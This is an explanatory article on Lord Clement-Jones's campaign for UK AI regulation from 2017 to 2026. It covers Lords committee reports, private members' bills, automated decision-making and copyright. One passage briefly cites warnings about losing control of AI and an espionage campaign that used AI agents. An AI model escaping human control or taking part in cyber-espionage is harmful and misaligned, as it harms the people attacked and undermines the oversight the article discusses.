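# Lord Clement-Jones on UK AI regulation, 2017 to 2026

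## Who is Lord Clement-Jones, and what did his Lords committee recommend?

Tim Clement-Jones is a British commercial lawyer and Liberal Democrat politician. He has sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, since 1998, and speaks there for his party on technology. In 2017 and 2018 he chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government against a general law on AI. He has since become one of Parliament's most persistent advocates of binding AI regulation, meaning duties that a regulator or court can enforce.

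He was a partner at DLA Piper, a large international law firm, and when he speaks on AI in the Lords he declares a paid role advising the firm on AI policy. Peers may hold outside jobs but must declare any that are relevant to a debate. It is hard to say whether this role would make him more or less favourable to AI regulation. A firm like DLA Piper has clients whom new AI rules would burden, but it also earns fees by explaining new rules to them.

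Lord Clement-Jones has co-chaired the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) on AI since about 2017. An APPG is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers interested in a subject. This one holds meetings where researchers, companies and campaigners brief parliamentarians. It has no official powers, and ministers don't have to reply to it. A select committee has more standing. One House of Parliament appoints it to take evidence and report, and by convention the government responds in writing, though it doesn't have to accept the committee's recommendations.

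### The 2018 inquiry

The Lords appointed the AI committee on 29 June 2017 to look at the technology's economic, ethical and social effects. Its 13 members included the sociologist Anthony Giddens, the film producer David Puttnam, the science writer Matt Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. They received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions. They also visited the AI company DeepMind, met start-ups and academics in Cambridge, and took a lesson in programming a neural network. The committee published its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, on 16 April 2018, with 74 recommendations.

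The committee reported more than four years before ChatGPT was released. By "AI" it meant narrow systems, each built for a particular task, and it saw "little to no progress" towards machines with the general abilities of a person. It discussed superintelligent machines but decided that the real risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". That judgement made the rest of its approach plausible, because financial and data regulators already have a claim to deal with dangers such as an unfair loan decision or a careless deal over patient records.

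Witnesses disagreed about whether AI needed a law of its own. Some thought existing law was enough. The trade body techUK argued that most worries about AI were really about data, which data protection law covered. Professor Robert Fisher and six other academics pointed out that most AI sits inside products that regulation and liability law already govern. Others feared acting too early. The law firm Kemp Little warned that detailed legislation can be nearly out of date by the time it is in force. But the Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted immediate action to stop algorithms from perpetuating injustice. Bristows, another law firm, thought regulation might even help AI to spread, since strict rules are often credited with making people trust aviation.

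The committee noticed that few witnesses could say what a new law should contain, which it saw as a weakness in the case for one. It found several of the arguments against a new law persuasive. Chris Reed, a law professor, thought it impossible to write one regime that would suit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden, a specialist in digital government, warned that if a law covered only software called AI, some suppliers would stop using the name.

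The committee also rejected the idea of a new AI regulator. The privacy group Big Brother Watch had asked for an independent body to inspect algorithms. The Open Rights Group, which also campaigns on privacy, disagreed, arguing that a new body might overlap with many existing ones and that it would be better to teach those about AI. Clement-Jones defended the committee's choice on the day of publication in an interview with AI Business, *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward* (2018).

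The committee concluded, "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate." It wanted existing regulators to handle AI in their own sectors. The Government Office for AI, a new unit in Whitehall, would look for gaps in the law with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body that ministers were then setting up. The committee knew this would give the regulators a lot more work. It wanted the National Audit Office, which checks public spending, to advise on whether the regulators had enough money, especially the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

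The phrase "at this stage" left room for later regulation. The committee wrote that its proposed ethical code could later become the basis for statutory regulation, and that the plans for the CDEI might serve as a blueprint for a regulator if the country came to need one. It already opposed deploying any AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could give a full explanation of its decisions, even if that meant delaying some uses of neural networks. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, thought the recommendations went too far and published *Lords' report recommendations would make the UK technology sector less competitive* (2018).

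### The five principles

In place of a statute, the committee proposed a cross-sector "AI code" that companies and public bodies could sign. It suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. AI should serve the common good and benefit humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair in the way it operates.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether they are individuals, families or whole communities.
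4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them flourish "mentally, emotionally and economically" alongside AI.
5. AI should never hold autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

The code would have no legal force, at least at first. An outside body, perhaps the CDEI, would check whether signatories kept to it and could withdraw its seal of approval from those that did not. Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, told the committee that voluntary measures would fail because people did not agree on what was acceptable, and that only law would work. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company made sure that staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer. The committee itself worried about a "meaningless box-ticking exercise". It still recommended a voluntary code, expecting that outside oversight and the commercial value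 of public trust would give companies a reason to comply.

In June 2018, BEIS, then the business department, published the *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). Ministers agreed outright that blanket regulation was inappropriate and pointed to a £10 million fund to help regulators adapt to new technologies. They neither accepted nor rejected the code, and said the CDEI would decide its own priorities after a public consultation.

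Clement-Jones called this "a mixed scorecard" when the Lords debated the report that November, according to *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. He welcomed the government's acceptance that AI needed an ethical approach, but wondered whether the CDEI would have the resources to produce a national framework. He still thought existing regulators should make sure companies behaved ethically.

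### The 2020 follow-up

A special inquiry committee ceases to exist when it reports, so its members had no formal way to check what ministers did next. In October 2020 the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other committees, reopened the subject with three evidence sessions. UK Parliament's *AI in the UK* (2020) described this as the first follow-up of its kind. Clement-Jones and four other members of the original committee took part, and the Liaison Committee published its report, *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, on 18 December.

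The peers did not change their position on a general AI law. They wrote that the challenges of AI "cannot currently be tackled by cross-cutting regulation" and that sector regulators were better placed to find the gaps. The law firm CMS wrote in its commentary *AI in the UK* that it was unclear what evidence supported this conclusion. The criticism is fair, because the same peers had raised concerns about gaps in the law on social media and facial recognition.

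In 2018 the peers had asked for agreement on ethical principles, but by 2020 they thought that agreement existed and the task was to get people to apply it. Many companies had written their own codes, and the peers warned that self-regulation alone risked "a lack of uniformity and enforceability", as CMS reported. They wanted the CDEI to publish national standards in two parts, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). One part would cover the ethical development of AI, including bias, and the other its use by businesses and policymakers.

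They also wanted the ICO to prepare a training course for other regulators by July 2021. This followed from their 2018 choice to rely on sector regulators to spot gaps in the law, which those regulators cannot do well unless they understand the technology.

Clement-Jones also wanted a stronger CDEI. In the summer of 2020, because the pandemic had closed exam halls, an algorithm helped to set pupils' A-level grades, and the government abandoned the results after a public outcry. That September he told the Lords that the affair had badly damaged trust in the government's use of AI, and asked whether it was "now crucial to put the CDEI on a statutory footing" (Hansard, 2020). An Act of Parliament would have fixed the Centre's duties and made it harder for ministers to reshape or close it. He later said the follow-up report urged the same thing.

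The other large proposal, made in 2020, was a standing Cabinet committee, a group of senior ministers who settle policy across departments. Its first job would be to commission and approve a five-year AI strategy. In 2018 the peers had asked only that the government make clear who "around the Cabinet table" was responsible for AI.

### What became of the recommendations

Ministers replied in February 2021 in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from DCMS, the department for digital policy. They did not set up the Cabinet committee, saying that several departments were responsible for AI and that this was a strength. But they left the idea open, saying a future national strategy would consider governance "at Government Department and Cabinet committee levels". The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* later covered ten years,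 twice as long as the peers had asked for. But in May 2022 Clement-Jones was still telling the Lords, in Hansard's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022), that the country needed a mechanism for coordination "at the highest level".

In November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in "We need to draw a line in the sand", that Andy Burnham would chair a Cabinet committee on AI. The announcement came almost six years after the recommendation for such a committee, and after a change of governing party, so it is not good evidence that the recommendation had influence.

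The plan to train regulators no longer had a deadline. Ministers passed it to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, which would first consider what training its members needed. According to the response, a training course "may result".

The CDEI never gained the statutory footing that the government had planned for it. When ministers advertised for an interim chair in January 2018, they wrote that they intended to give the Centre a basis in law "in due course". In the 2021 response they were still considering what its functions should be. They listed plans to monitor AI, work with partners and test possible interventions, but none to enforce a code. The peers had once seen the Centre as a possible blueprint for a regulator, but in February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a civil service team inside the science and technology department.

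The AI code did not appear in the form the committee wanted either. The government published ethical guidance for the public sector, but the 2020 follow-up found that this guidance did not provide a foundation for a countrywide framework. In May 2022 the minister, Lord Parkinson, told peers that the government was still considering whether it needed cross-cutting principles. The government published five principles in a white paper in March 2023. *Governance of AI*, a report by a House of Commons committee, lists them as safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress.

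Fairness and intelligibility appear in both the committee's five principles and the government's five. The government's headings do not include the common good, the right to education or the ban on autonomous power to harm. They do include the right to contest a decision, which has no direct counterpart in the committee's list. The committee wanted companies to sign a code and an outside body to hold them to it, whereas the government intends regulators to apply its principles within their existing powers.

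By then Steven Croft, a member of the original committee, had publicly reassessed its principles. Croft, who was Bishop of Oxford at the time, had a particular stake in them because Clement-Jones credited him with the idea and he had served for three years on the CDEI's board. In the May 2022 debate, recorded in Hansard as *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, he told the Lords that the committee had started with ten principles and cut them to five, which were "not perfect, in hindsight."

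He did not say which of the principles he would reword. Most of his criticism was about implementation. He said intelligibility and fairness were much easier to state than to practise when algorithms were making decisions about sentencing, jobs and the care of children. He thought a separate approach for each field was right, but that it needed a strong coordinating body, which the country lacked. He thought the government had done worst on education. On the fifth principle, he considered the issue of autonomous weapons unresolved.

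He went furthest on the first principle, saying that spreading the benefits of AI fairly "simply will not happen without national and international regulation and investment". In 2018 his committee had hoped that shared principles and the existing regulators would be enough for the time being. Clement-Jones had begun to doubt this too, and said in the same debate that accountability and transparency now called for "some horizontality", meaning rules that apply in every sector.

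## Why did he come to want binding AI law?

In May 2022 Clement-Jones was still asking for fairly little. He wanted regulation to require impact and risk assessment, audit and monitoring, and he wanted ministers to consider what rules would suit uses of AI that were "genuinely high risk and high impact", according to Hansard. One reason was that the EU was preparing an AI Act that would apply to some companies outside the EU, so British firms would have to meet cross-sector rules whatever the UK did. He was also worried about the public sector, because he could see no mechanism for making departments and councils comply with the government's guidance on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely determine decisions about people.

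### The white paper and the Holmes bill

The Conservative government's 2023 white paper gave existing regulators five principles to apply but no new powers. That December the minister, Viscount Camrose, told the Lords that every regulator could already act on AI and that this "adaptive model" had not left Britain behind any other country, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes Hansard.

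In a speech in March 2024, Clement-Jones complained of the white paper's "timidity" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*). He said ministers expected the regulators to coordinate with one another but had named no lead regulator. He added that ministers did not seem to realise there were gaps, such as the workplace, which had no effective regulator.

He did not present this as a change of mind. He said that policy had started well in 2017 and that the government had then settled for a minimalist approach. His account is partly right, because his committee had rejected a general law on the understanding that official bodies would look for gaps and regulators would have the means to fill them. But he had reversed his position on whether one regime could cover all AI. The committee had also accepted that no single regime could suit every kind, and he now said that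 AI needed "a comprehensive cross-sectoral approach".

He was speaking in support of the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond had introduced in 2023. It was a private member's bill, meaning that its sponsor was not a minister, and few of these become law without government support. Holmes explained its clauses to the Lords in the same debate, recorded in Hansard. The bill would create:

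- an AI authority to look across the existing regulators for gaps, and to check whether laws such as those on consumer protection could cope with AI;
- a set of principles in statute, many of them from the government's own white paper;
- regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products on real customers under a regulator's supervision;
- a responsible officer for AI in each organisation that uses it, which in a start-up could be a small part of somebody's job;
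- duties to label products and services that use AI, and to report to the authority any third-party data or intellectual property used;
- a programme of public engagement;
- a power for ministers to create offences and fines later, by regulations.

Holmes said the authority would not be a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator". A law would give it roughly the job that the 2018 committee had wanted the Office for AI and the CDEI to do without one.

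IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported in *Proposed UK AI regulation bill receives second reading in House of Lords* that more than 20 peers spoke, most of them warmly. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former Lord Chief Justice, thought the government's basic mistake was to leave the current system of regulators in place. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, said she could not support the bill.

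Clement-Jones called Holmes's bill "a really good start" but wanted more. He preferred the approach the Commons science committee had recommended the year before, with cross-sector rules scaled to risk and further rules for sectors such as financial services. These would apply to companies that develop AI as well as those that adopt it, and people harmed by AI would have a route to redress. The bill lapsed before the 2024 general election. Holmes then introduced a second version, which was before the Lords in May 2025 (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*).

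### The book

Clement-Jones's book, *Living with the Algorithm: Servant or Master?*, also came out in March 2024. It is a short policy guide, written with help from Coran Darling, another AI specialist at DLA Piper. The book argues that AI could improve healthcare, education and much else, but that people will not trust or accept it if they think nobody is dealing with the dangers. In a passage quoted by Sinclair (2024), Clement-Jones writes that failure to recognise the risks "will undermine much of the work of innovators". On this view, a government that ignores the risks in order to help the industry ends up harming it.

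Many of the risks he describes are ordinary. The Law Gazette's review, *Living with the Algorithm*, discusses systems that decide on benefits, credit or job applications after training on data skewed against certain groups. Clement-Jones also argues that keeping an official involved in each decision is not enough. According to Chng (2025), in *Book Review*, a system that only advises can still do immense harm if it advises on a whole population.

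Clement-Jones proposes a governance framework in which regulators assess how risky a use of AI is and set guardrails where the outcome matters most. Chng, a technology lawyer in Singapore, reports him warning that focusing on "innovation-friendly" regulation can mislead regulators. Yet the publisher of his book *Living with the Algorithm* says it offers "innovation-friendly approaches to regulation". Presumably he objects to making innovation-friendliness the aim, since he also argues that good regulation will help innovation anyway.

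The book is less detailed about the law he wants. Chng admired the book but wished it were much longer and discussed in more depth how to reduce the risks. Clement-Jones said it "has only scratched the surface", and told Sinclair it would be very difficult to make sure that adopters as well as developers got things right.

### Certainty and trust

Clement-Jones often argues that regulation is good for business. He made the case at length in a May 2025 speech, published in extracts by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Many companies hesitate to adopt AI, he said, because they do not know who will be liable if it goes wrong or whether the public will accept it. Clear rules, he argued, would settle who is liable and help win public acceptance. They would also let companies invest without worrying that a court might later hold them responsible for a misuse they had not foreseen.

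This is a plausible account of how regulation could help, but he offered little evidence that it does. A later Liberal Democrat motion, *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, passed in September 2026, noted that 71% of UK businesses call unclear rules a barrier to adopting AI, and that 57% of the banking sector sees regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to investment. These figures suggest that businesses want clarity, but they do not show that businesses want a new law, because a firm promise not to legislate would also reduce uncertainty.

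For public trust, he relies on polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI. On 4 June 2026 he told the Lords that, according to the institute, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and 48% oppose loosening the rules to match other countries (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The first figure is strong evidence of demand for a regulator. The second, at just under half, shows weaker support than he implied. His argument about adoption depends on people using AI more if they get the regulator they want, which neither figure measures.

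### Voluntary commitments

By 2026 he was making a further argument, based on what AI systems could do. He had hinted at it the previous June, when he described AI as potentially more autonomous than earlier technologies (Clement-Jones, 2025, *AI regulation does not stifle innovation*). In January 2026 he told the Lords that "voluntary approaches are failing". He wanted binding legislation before the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which would match human abilities in every domain, or superintelligence, which would surpass them all. He asked for "clear mandates, not advisory powers", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026).

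In support, he cited warnings from leading researchers about losing control of AI, and a large cyber-espionage campaign using AI agents that the AI company Anthropic had detected in September 2025. He also cited an engineering institution's finding that 46% of senior managers do not understand the technology. This evidence suggests that AI is risky and that many organisations are badly prepared for it, but it does not show that AI companies have broken their voluntary commitments or that a law would have stopped the espionage.

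His better evidence comes from the UK. His 2022 complaint about public bodies concerned guidance with nobody to enforce it. Holmes (2026) likewise argues in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* that the white paper's principles are followed only partly or not at all because they are voluntary.

In the June 2026 debate, peers drew opposite lessons from Anthropic's voluntary decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic had let the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) test the model. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, said Anthropic's conduct showed that AI companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, had already warned that a "more blindly profit-driven company" might not hold back such a model in future. A law on dangerous models matters most for the least careful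 developer, and Anthropic's conduct is weak evidence of what that developer would do.

### Common standards

Clement-Jones also wants countries to agree on technical standards for AI. In March 2024 he listed standards for risk and impact assessment, testing, audit, ethical design and consumer assurance. A developer that met the agreed standards could sell its product in several countries, and buyers could trust it, even if some countries made the standards compulsory and others did not. Lawyers call this interoperability. He thought Britain could help lead this work through the British Standards Institution and the AI Standards Hub at the Alan Turing Institute.

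His main example is ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. At a conference in May 2025 he said several companies were already adopting it, and that with international standards "it won't matter quite so much how you regulate by jurisdiction". Navrina Singh, who runs Credo AI, was on the same panel and doubted that such a standard would be enough. According to Hogg's report, she said that it could not show what was happening inside a company's AI systems in a particular use, and that firms "just trying to check the box" had already lost. Credo AI sells AI governance tools, so it has an interest in the answer, but the 2018 committee had the same fear about its own voluntary code.

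Clement-Jones treats standards as a supplement to law. By January 2026 he was proposing ISO standards as a basis for the binding legislation he wanted, to "be applied where appropriate". Companies' adoption of ISO 42001 is evidence that they find a common standard useful, but it does not yet show that the standard makes their AI safer.

### Labour's missing bill

Labour came to power in July 2024 having promised binding regulation of the developers of the most powerful AI models. The government repeated the commitment in that month's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative plans. According to *Part 1* (2026), by the law firm RPC, the planned bill would have turned companies' voluntary commitments into legal duties. Observers expected the bill in late 2024, but the government delayed it, apparently to stay closer to the United States.

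In January 2025 ministers published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth based on recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson in the Commons, replied that safety and innovation "must go hand in hand", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford's ideas included a central body that could license AI pilots and override sector regulations for them. Malcolm Dowden of the law firm Pinsent Masons thought the recommendations would shift regulators' focus from regulating towards promoting innovation, and might weaken the Information Commissioner's Office.

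Clement-Jones raised a similar worry in June 2026 about the government's planned regulating for growth bill. Ministers had suggested that after a successful sandbox pilot they might permanently disapply the law in question. He said this could become a "Henry VIII power grab". Henry VIII powers let ministers change an Act of Parliament without a new Act. He does not object to sandboxes themselves, and had praised them the year before as a way of "de-risking AI development".

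Meanwhile he kept asking about the AI bill. In July 2025 he pressed the science minister, Lord Vallance, who said that the government was consulting on legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In September Vallance said only that the consultation would not be that month: "it will not be September" (Parallel Parliament, *Open Artificial Intelligence Service*, 2025). Hersey wrote in *The UK has everything it needs to regulate AI. So will it?* (2026) that by January 2026 it was no longer clear whether a bill would ever appear.

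The King's Speech of May 2026 did not include an AI bill. When Collins asked where the bill was, the minister Kanishka Narayan answered that the government had a clear strategy and had delivered 75% of the Action Plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026).

In June Clement-Jones accused ministers of abandoning a manifesto commitment "without explanation", and asked why they would not use their mandate to bring in a cross-sector framework. He was right that Labour had not kept its promise, but that promise was for a narrower bill and did not give it a mandate for everything he wanted. The bill would have covered a few developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and would have done little directly for a jobseeker rejected by an ordinary recruitment program.

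### The case against a cross-sector law

Holmes had called the June 2026 debate to ask ministers about the case for a cross-sector bill. Most speakers wanted more regulation, but the opponents made some serious arguments.

Lord Young of Acton warned that red tape would favour large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over "scrappy upstarts". He also feared that Britain would lose its place as third in the world in AI if it regulated heavily. He preferred a transnational framework, negotiated first with the United States and built into trade agreements. His argument about compliance costs is a good one against a law that places the same duties on every business, but weaker against Labour's original plan, which would have applied only to the companies with the most powerful models. Holmes had tried to address the problem by making the duties in his bill proportionate, though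 a small firm would still have to work out what was proportionate.

Two former Conservative ministers opposed a single AI regulator. Lord Markham said no one body could act across business, health, education, defence and the media, and that it was more manageable to make each regulator responsible for AI in its own area. He accepted that some things needed controls, such as chatbots that give out knowledge about biological weapons. But he saw AI as a winner-takes-all contest, in which a country that restrained itself would be vulnerable to those that did not.

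Lord Harper wanted existing regulators to apply a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth. He supported a "relatively short piece of legislation" to make them do so. He opposed creating a new regulator but, like Clement-Jones, would give the principles legal force.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, agreed that regulation and growth were "not a trade-off". She defended point-of-use regulation, in which existing regulators govern how their own sectors use AI and nobody separately regulates its development. She said that regulators know their markets, including the risks to consumers and the balance between established firms and new ones, and that they have different statutory duties. An energy regulator has to think about decarbonisation, for instance, so applying the same rule everywhere may not be the best policy. In January the government had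 written to 19 regulators asking them to publish plans for safe innovation with AI.

Holmes asked Lloyd what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and how a citizen who encounters AI in health, tax and education can expect consistent treatment. Lloyd answered only the second question, saying that consistency is not always the most important principle. The first is harder for her position, because a system that regulates AI at the point of use can protect people only where there is a regulator.

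When Harper asked why the government had dropped its plan to legislate, Lloyd repeated that AI has many applications and that sector regulators understand them. That is a reason not to have one law for every use, but it does not explain why ministers gave up binding rules for the developers of frontier models, whose risks can arise before any sector starts using them.

### Developers or users?

Clement-Jones had raised this objection in January, when he interrupted Lord Leong, who was speaking for the government, to ask whether regulating AI at the point of use was "giving a free pass to general AI developers". Leong replied that AI has several layers, including infrastructure, data and models, and asked, "At which level are we going to regulate?" He said the government was still trying to find out what was best and for now regulated AI at the level of its users.

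Leong's question is reasonable. Rules on models could affect harmless uses, and rules on infrastructure could affect many things that are not AI. But existing law already covers some users, while the government's uncertainty about the other layers left developers with few duties. A hospital or an employer that buys an AI system may be unable to inspect or correct how the developer trained it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a select committee of MPs and peers, addressed the same problem in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. It found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. The committee thought responsibility should rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. This answers Leong better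 than Clement-Jones did in January because it offers a way to choose the level. Some duties would fall on developers and others on users, depending on who can do something about the risk.

The committee called for an AI bill. Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, wanted a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and a ban on using AI to infer people's emotions, as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. Sobel said no country yet had an approach to AI that was fit for purpose. But Clement-Jones had told the Lords in January that Britain lagged behind the EU, South Korea, Singapore and even China.

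He had already moved to the idea of a single regulator. In spring 2026 he and Collins published *A Liberal Vision for AI*. They had consulted more than 100 organisations and people, including Anthropic, Google and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to *Sign Up*, Collins's web form for the paper. On 22 April the party set out the main proposals of its AI policy paper in *Lib Dems announce plan for AI Digital Independence* (2026). The proposals included a "single, powerful AI regulator" to enforce a statutory code of ethics, with safety and bias testing built into AI systems. In 2018 his committee had rejected a new regulator and wanted its own code to be voluntary.

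The AI motion at the Liberal Democrats' conference that September originally proposed widening the AISI's remit to include ethical considerations. Clement-Jones successfully moved an amendment that replaced ethical considerations with frontier AI systems posing a material risk of serious harm. Members passed the amended motion, which supported "enforceable multilateral standards" for AI but did not mention a single regulator or a British AI bill.

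## What specific laws has he tried to change?

Clement-Jones also tried to change the law on particular uses of AI while he argued for a general AI law, usually by backing amendments to government bills. His most detailed proposal was a bill of his own, the Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill. It would have set rules for how public bodies, such as councils, government departments, NHS trusts and police forces, use software to make decisions about people or to advise the officials who make them.

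It was his second attempt. In the 2021–22 session he had introduced a Public Authority Algorithm Bill, which would also have created a minister for standards in algorithm use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithm Bill [HL] 2021-22*, but that bill lapsed.

### A benefits claim under his bill

The text on UK Parliament's website applies to any technology that "assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers". It exempts national security, systems being tested, and tools that only calculate a formula staff could work out by hand.

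For example, a council that wanted to buy software to score housing benefit claims for fraud risk would first have to complete a transparency record. The record would have to explain what the system does, why the council wants it, how it would affect decisions and how staff would oversee it.

Before using the software, the council would also have to complete an impact assessment, in which it weighed the benefits against the risks to claimants and staff and explained how it had reduced those risks. Someone outside the council would have to check that the system worked and was accurate. The council would have to test it for bias, for example by checking whether it flagged disabled claimants more often than others with similar claims. The council would have to publish both documents and update them whenever the system's functions or scope changed.

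The council would then give notice on a public register that software would play a part in these decisions. If the council stopped a claimant's payments after a high score, she would have a right to a "meaningful and personalised explanation". Telling her that the rent she declared did not match her landlord's figure might be enough, but a general description of the software would not.

The official who made the final decision would need the authority and competence to overrule the score. The system would have to log its operation, including whether the official followed its recommendation, and the council would normally keep the logs for at least five years. An auditor could use them to check whether officials were simply accepting every score.

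The claimant could challenge the decision through an independent dispute resolution service, which ministers would have to make available. If the supplier's contract or trade secrets prevented the council from assessing the system properly, the council would not be allowed to use it.

The bill had some large gaps. It covered only systems that authorities developed or bought at least six months after it became law, so it seems to have left out most of the tools already in use. It also created no fines and no regulator, so a claimant whose council ignored the rules would have had to go to the dispute service or to court.

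### The minister's reply

Clement-Jones introduced the bill on 9 September 2024, and the Lords debated it on 13 December. Parallel Parliament's record of the bill (2024) shows that he had many examples of harm. Big Brother Watch had found that councils' algorithms secretly gave fraud risk scores to about 540,000 benefits applicants, and that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 housing benefit claimants. The Home Office had dropped a visa-sorting algorithm in 2020 after campaigners challenged it as racist.

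The minister, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, agreed that some of these examples were shocking but said the government had "reservations" about the bill. Departments already had to publish details of their algorithms under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). Ministers had made the standard compulsory through policy rather than law so they could keep testing and improving it. It includes questions about a tool's risks and the alternatives to it, so Jones thought it covered much of what an impact assessment would. People could also rely on data protection law and complain to its regulator, the ICO.

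This reply does not help much with the benefits claim. The safeguards Jones described apply to decisions that software makes alone. They do not apply if an official properly considers the score before stopping the payment, even if the score was the main reason for stopping it. The claimant could appeal to a tribunal, but would find it hard to challenge a score they had not been told about.

The government's policy had also been slow to take effect. Clement-Jones said that public bodies seemed to have published only nine records since 2022. Publication then sped up. Jones (2025) wrote to the Conservative spokesman, Viscount Camrose, that the government had published 14 more, and another ten followed by early February. Clement-Jones still objected that the standard did not cover councils or police forces. Lord Leong replied for the government that it did cover councils, though Jones had said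 in December that it was only recommended outside central government.

Camrose supported the bill's aims but thought it too prescriptive. He said that "algorithmic" could describe processes that have nothing to do with computers, and that nobody could reassess a system after every update when some systems change daily. Neither criticism quite fits the text, which covers only technology and requires a new assessment only when functions or scope change. But he was right that the bill was very broad, because it could cover even an ordinary spreadsheet that assists someone's judgement.

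Baroness Lane-Fox, who chaired a government panel on digital services, sympathised with the bill but warned that similar rules in Canada had been heavy and expensive to implement. Clement-Jones said that he had based the bill on the Canadian directive and that it was "perfectly practical", but neither of them gave any costs.

Lord Tarassenko pointed out that a large language model may answer the same question differently each time, and that its developer can change or withdraw it. The bill's logs would record what such a system had done, but an authority might be unable to reproduce the decision. Tarassenko wanted the government to fund its own models for this kind of work.

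No peer proposed an amendment, and the Lords passed the bill on 7 February 2025. It then stalled in the Commons, where UK Parliament still listed it that September. The bill lapsed when the session ended on 29 April 2026 because, as the Institute for Government explains, private members' bills cannot carry over into a new session.

### Automated decisions after the 2025 Act

The data protection reforms that Jones mentioned became law in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. They replaced Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricted decisions that software makes alone and that have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. An organisation could make such a decision only if the person had explicitly consented, a contract with that person made it necessary, or another law authorised it.

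Organisations can now make these decisions in most circumstances, as long as they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

An employer used to need one of the three justifications before letting software reject job applicants by itself. Now it can usually do so without one, and it is up to the rejected applicant to object.

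Clement-Jones accused ministers of "watering down" people's right not to be subject to automated decisions. He wanted people to keep that right, rather than only be able to complain afterwards. He tabled amendments to the data bill on the same subjects as his own bill, and the Labour peer Lord Knight suggested that some might use the same text. He lost on the main point, and the Act contains the looser rule.

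Jones said the reforms would help organisations use automation to support growth, productivity and public services, while keeping high standards of data protection. She also pointed out that the new law requires human involvement to be meaningful. An employer can't avoid the safeguards by having a manager approve every rejection without looking at it. This is an improvement. A committee chaired by Baroness Hamwee, a Liberal Democrat, had heard two Home Secretaries promise to keep a human in the loop, and had worried that this might mean someone clicking once at the end of the process.

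The government made one further concession, promising an ICO code on automated decisions in the public and private sectors. Clement-Jones welcomed the code but still wanted compulsory impact assessments and a ban on systems that nobody can scrutinise.

### Copyright and training data

Debate on the data bill also included a long dispute about copyright. Developers train generative AI on huge numbers of books, songs, pictures and articles, often without asking the owners. In December 2024 the government proposed to allow this unless an owner opted out. Many writers and musicians thought that opting out would be impractical and that AI companies would use their work to compete with them. Some AI companies disliked the plan too, because other countries had looser rules.

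Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and film director, led the opposition in the Lords, and Clement-Jones supported her. Her amendments would have made developers disclose the copyrighted material in their training data. Copyright owners can't easily enforce their rights or ask for payment without knowing who has used their work.

According to Parallel Parliament (2025), the Lords passed her first amendments, the government removed them in the Commons, and Liberal Democrat MPs then tried to restore them. In May 2025 peers voted for a new version by 272 to 125, as the News Media Coalition's *Pressure Increases to Ensure AI Firms Pay Up* reports. Ministers said the bill was the wrong one for the subject. The two Houses exchanged the bill several more times before the Lords gave way. The Act does not require developers to disclose anything, but it obliged the government to publish an economic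 impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI.

The UK government published that report, *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. Most of the 11,520 consultation responses had rejected the opt-out plan, which Clement-Jones's side also opposed, and ministers no longer preferred it. But they did not adopt Kidron's alternative, which his side supported. They said they would gather more evidence, work with industry on best practice for transparency, and leave copyright law unchanged until they were confident that a reform would work.

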